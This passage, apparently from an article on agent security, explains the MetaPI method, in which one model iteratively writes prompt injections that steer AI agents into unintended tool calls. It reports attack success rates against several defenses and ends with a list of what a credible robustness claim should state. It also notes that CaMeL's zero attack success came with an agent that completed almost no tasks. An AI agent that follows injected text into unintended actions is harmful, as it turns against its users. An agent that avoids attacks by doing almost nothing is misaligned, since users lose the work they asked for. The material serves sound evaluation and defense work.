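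A second language model then writes the attack. It receives the user's task, the recorded run, the insertion point and the goal. MetaPI replays the run up to that point, inserts the text and lets the agent continue. It grades the result on four levels: no sign of the intended call, a call to the wrong tool, the right tool with wrong arguments, or a full match. The attacking model uses this feedback to revise its best text so far, for up to 12 rounds. For a final test, MetaPI runs the agent again from the beginning.

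The paper uses "payload" for the whole injected text that this search produces, including the carrier. Saying that MetaPI optimizes payloads therefore doesn't mean that it keeps a carrier fixed and varies the goal.

From 150 tasks in three benchmarks, Wang and colleagues generated 183 attacks. AppWorld simulates a personal assistant, VitaBench customer service, and Terminal-Bench work on a command line. These are some of the results for agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, with the rate of successful attacks followed by the score on ordinary tasks without an attack:

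| Defense | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% and 82.5% | 45.9% and 96.0% | 44.4% and 82.2% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% and 80.4% | 20.0% and 92.6% | 37.8% and 77.8% |
| MELON | 35.4% and 65.1% | 25.9% and 88.5% | 26.7% and 66.7% |
| PromptArmor | 35.4% and 78.0% | 43.5% and 90.5% | 35.6% and 82.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% and 33.7% | – | 0.0% and 0.0% |

MELON and PromptArmor, a detector that deletes suspicious passages, had reported near-zero attack success on AgentDojo. The new goals and attack texts exposed a weakness that AgentDojo had not. CaMeL's attack success rates of zero are harder to interpret, because its agent completed no tasks on Terminal-Bench and the main success rates count an attack as a failure even if its text never reached the agent. An agent can therefore score well by doing too little to encounter the attack.

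The attacks behind these results are more adaptive if the search ran against the defended agent rather than the undefended one. MetaPI can run the search with the defense in place and tell the attacking model how the defense works.

Each text has one goal, so MetaPI fills only one cell in each row of the carrier-by-payload table. The results cover a wide range of goals but don't show how many goals any single carrier would work for. The 183 texts may also contain far fewer than 183 different carriers, because one model wrote them all and could have reused the same few ideas.

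MetaPI's goals would still make good columns for a full table. A tester could take the texts that succeeded, replace the goal in each with 20 others that suit the same place, and run the agent again. Replacing the goal may be difficult for action deflection, where the carrier often blends into the user's task. On AppWorld, deflection attacks succeeded more often than attacks that added an action, so the most successful texts may be the hardest to retarget.

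The low cost of the search limits how much an attacker would gain from retargeting here. Generating the benchmark cost $0.32–0.39 per attack, and the median search took five to nine rounds, so an attacker could search again for each goal.

### What a credible claim states

- the versions of the model and its defenses, the tools the agent had, and the surfaces tested
- how many distinct carriers and goals the test used, and which of them the developers had used to build the defense
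- separate success rates for known carriers with new payloads, new carriers with known payloads, both new, and carriers developed against the defense
- how many attempts the attacker had, what feedback it received, and whether the rate is per attempt or per scenario
- the rule for success, and how the test counted attacks that never reached the agent
- the best carrier's success on goals not used to select it, its reach, and the most harmful action it achieved
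- an interval that treats trials with the same carrier as a group, with the source of the assumed correlation if no attack succeeded
- how many ordinary tasks the defended agent completed
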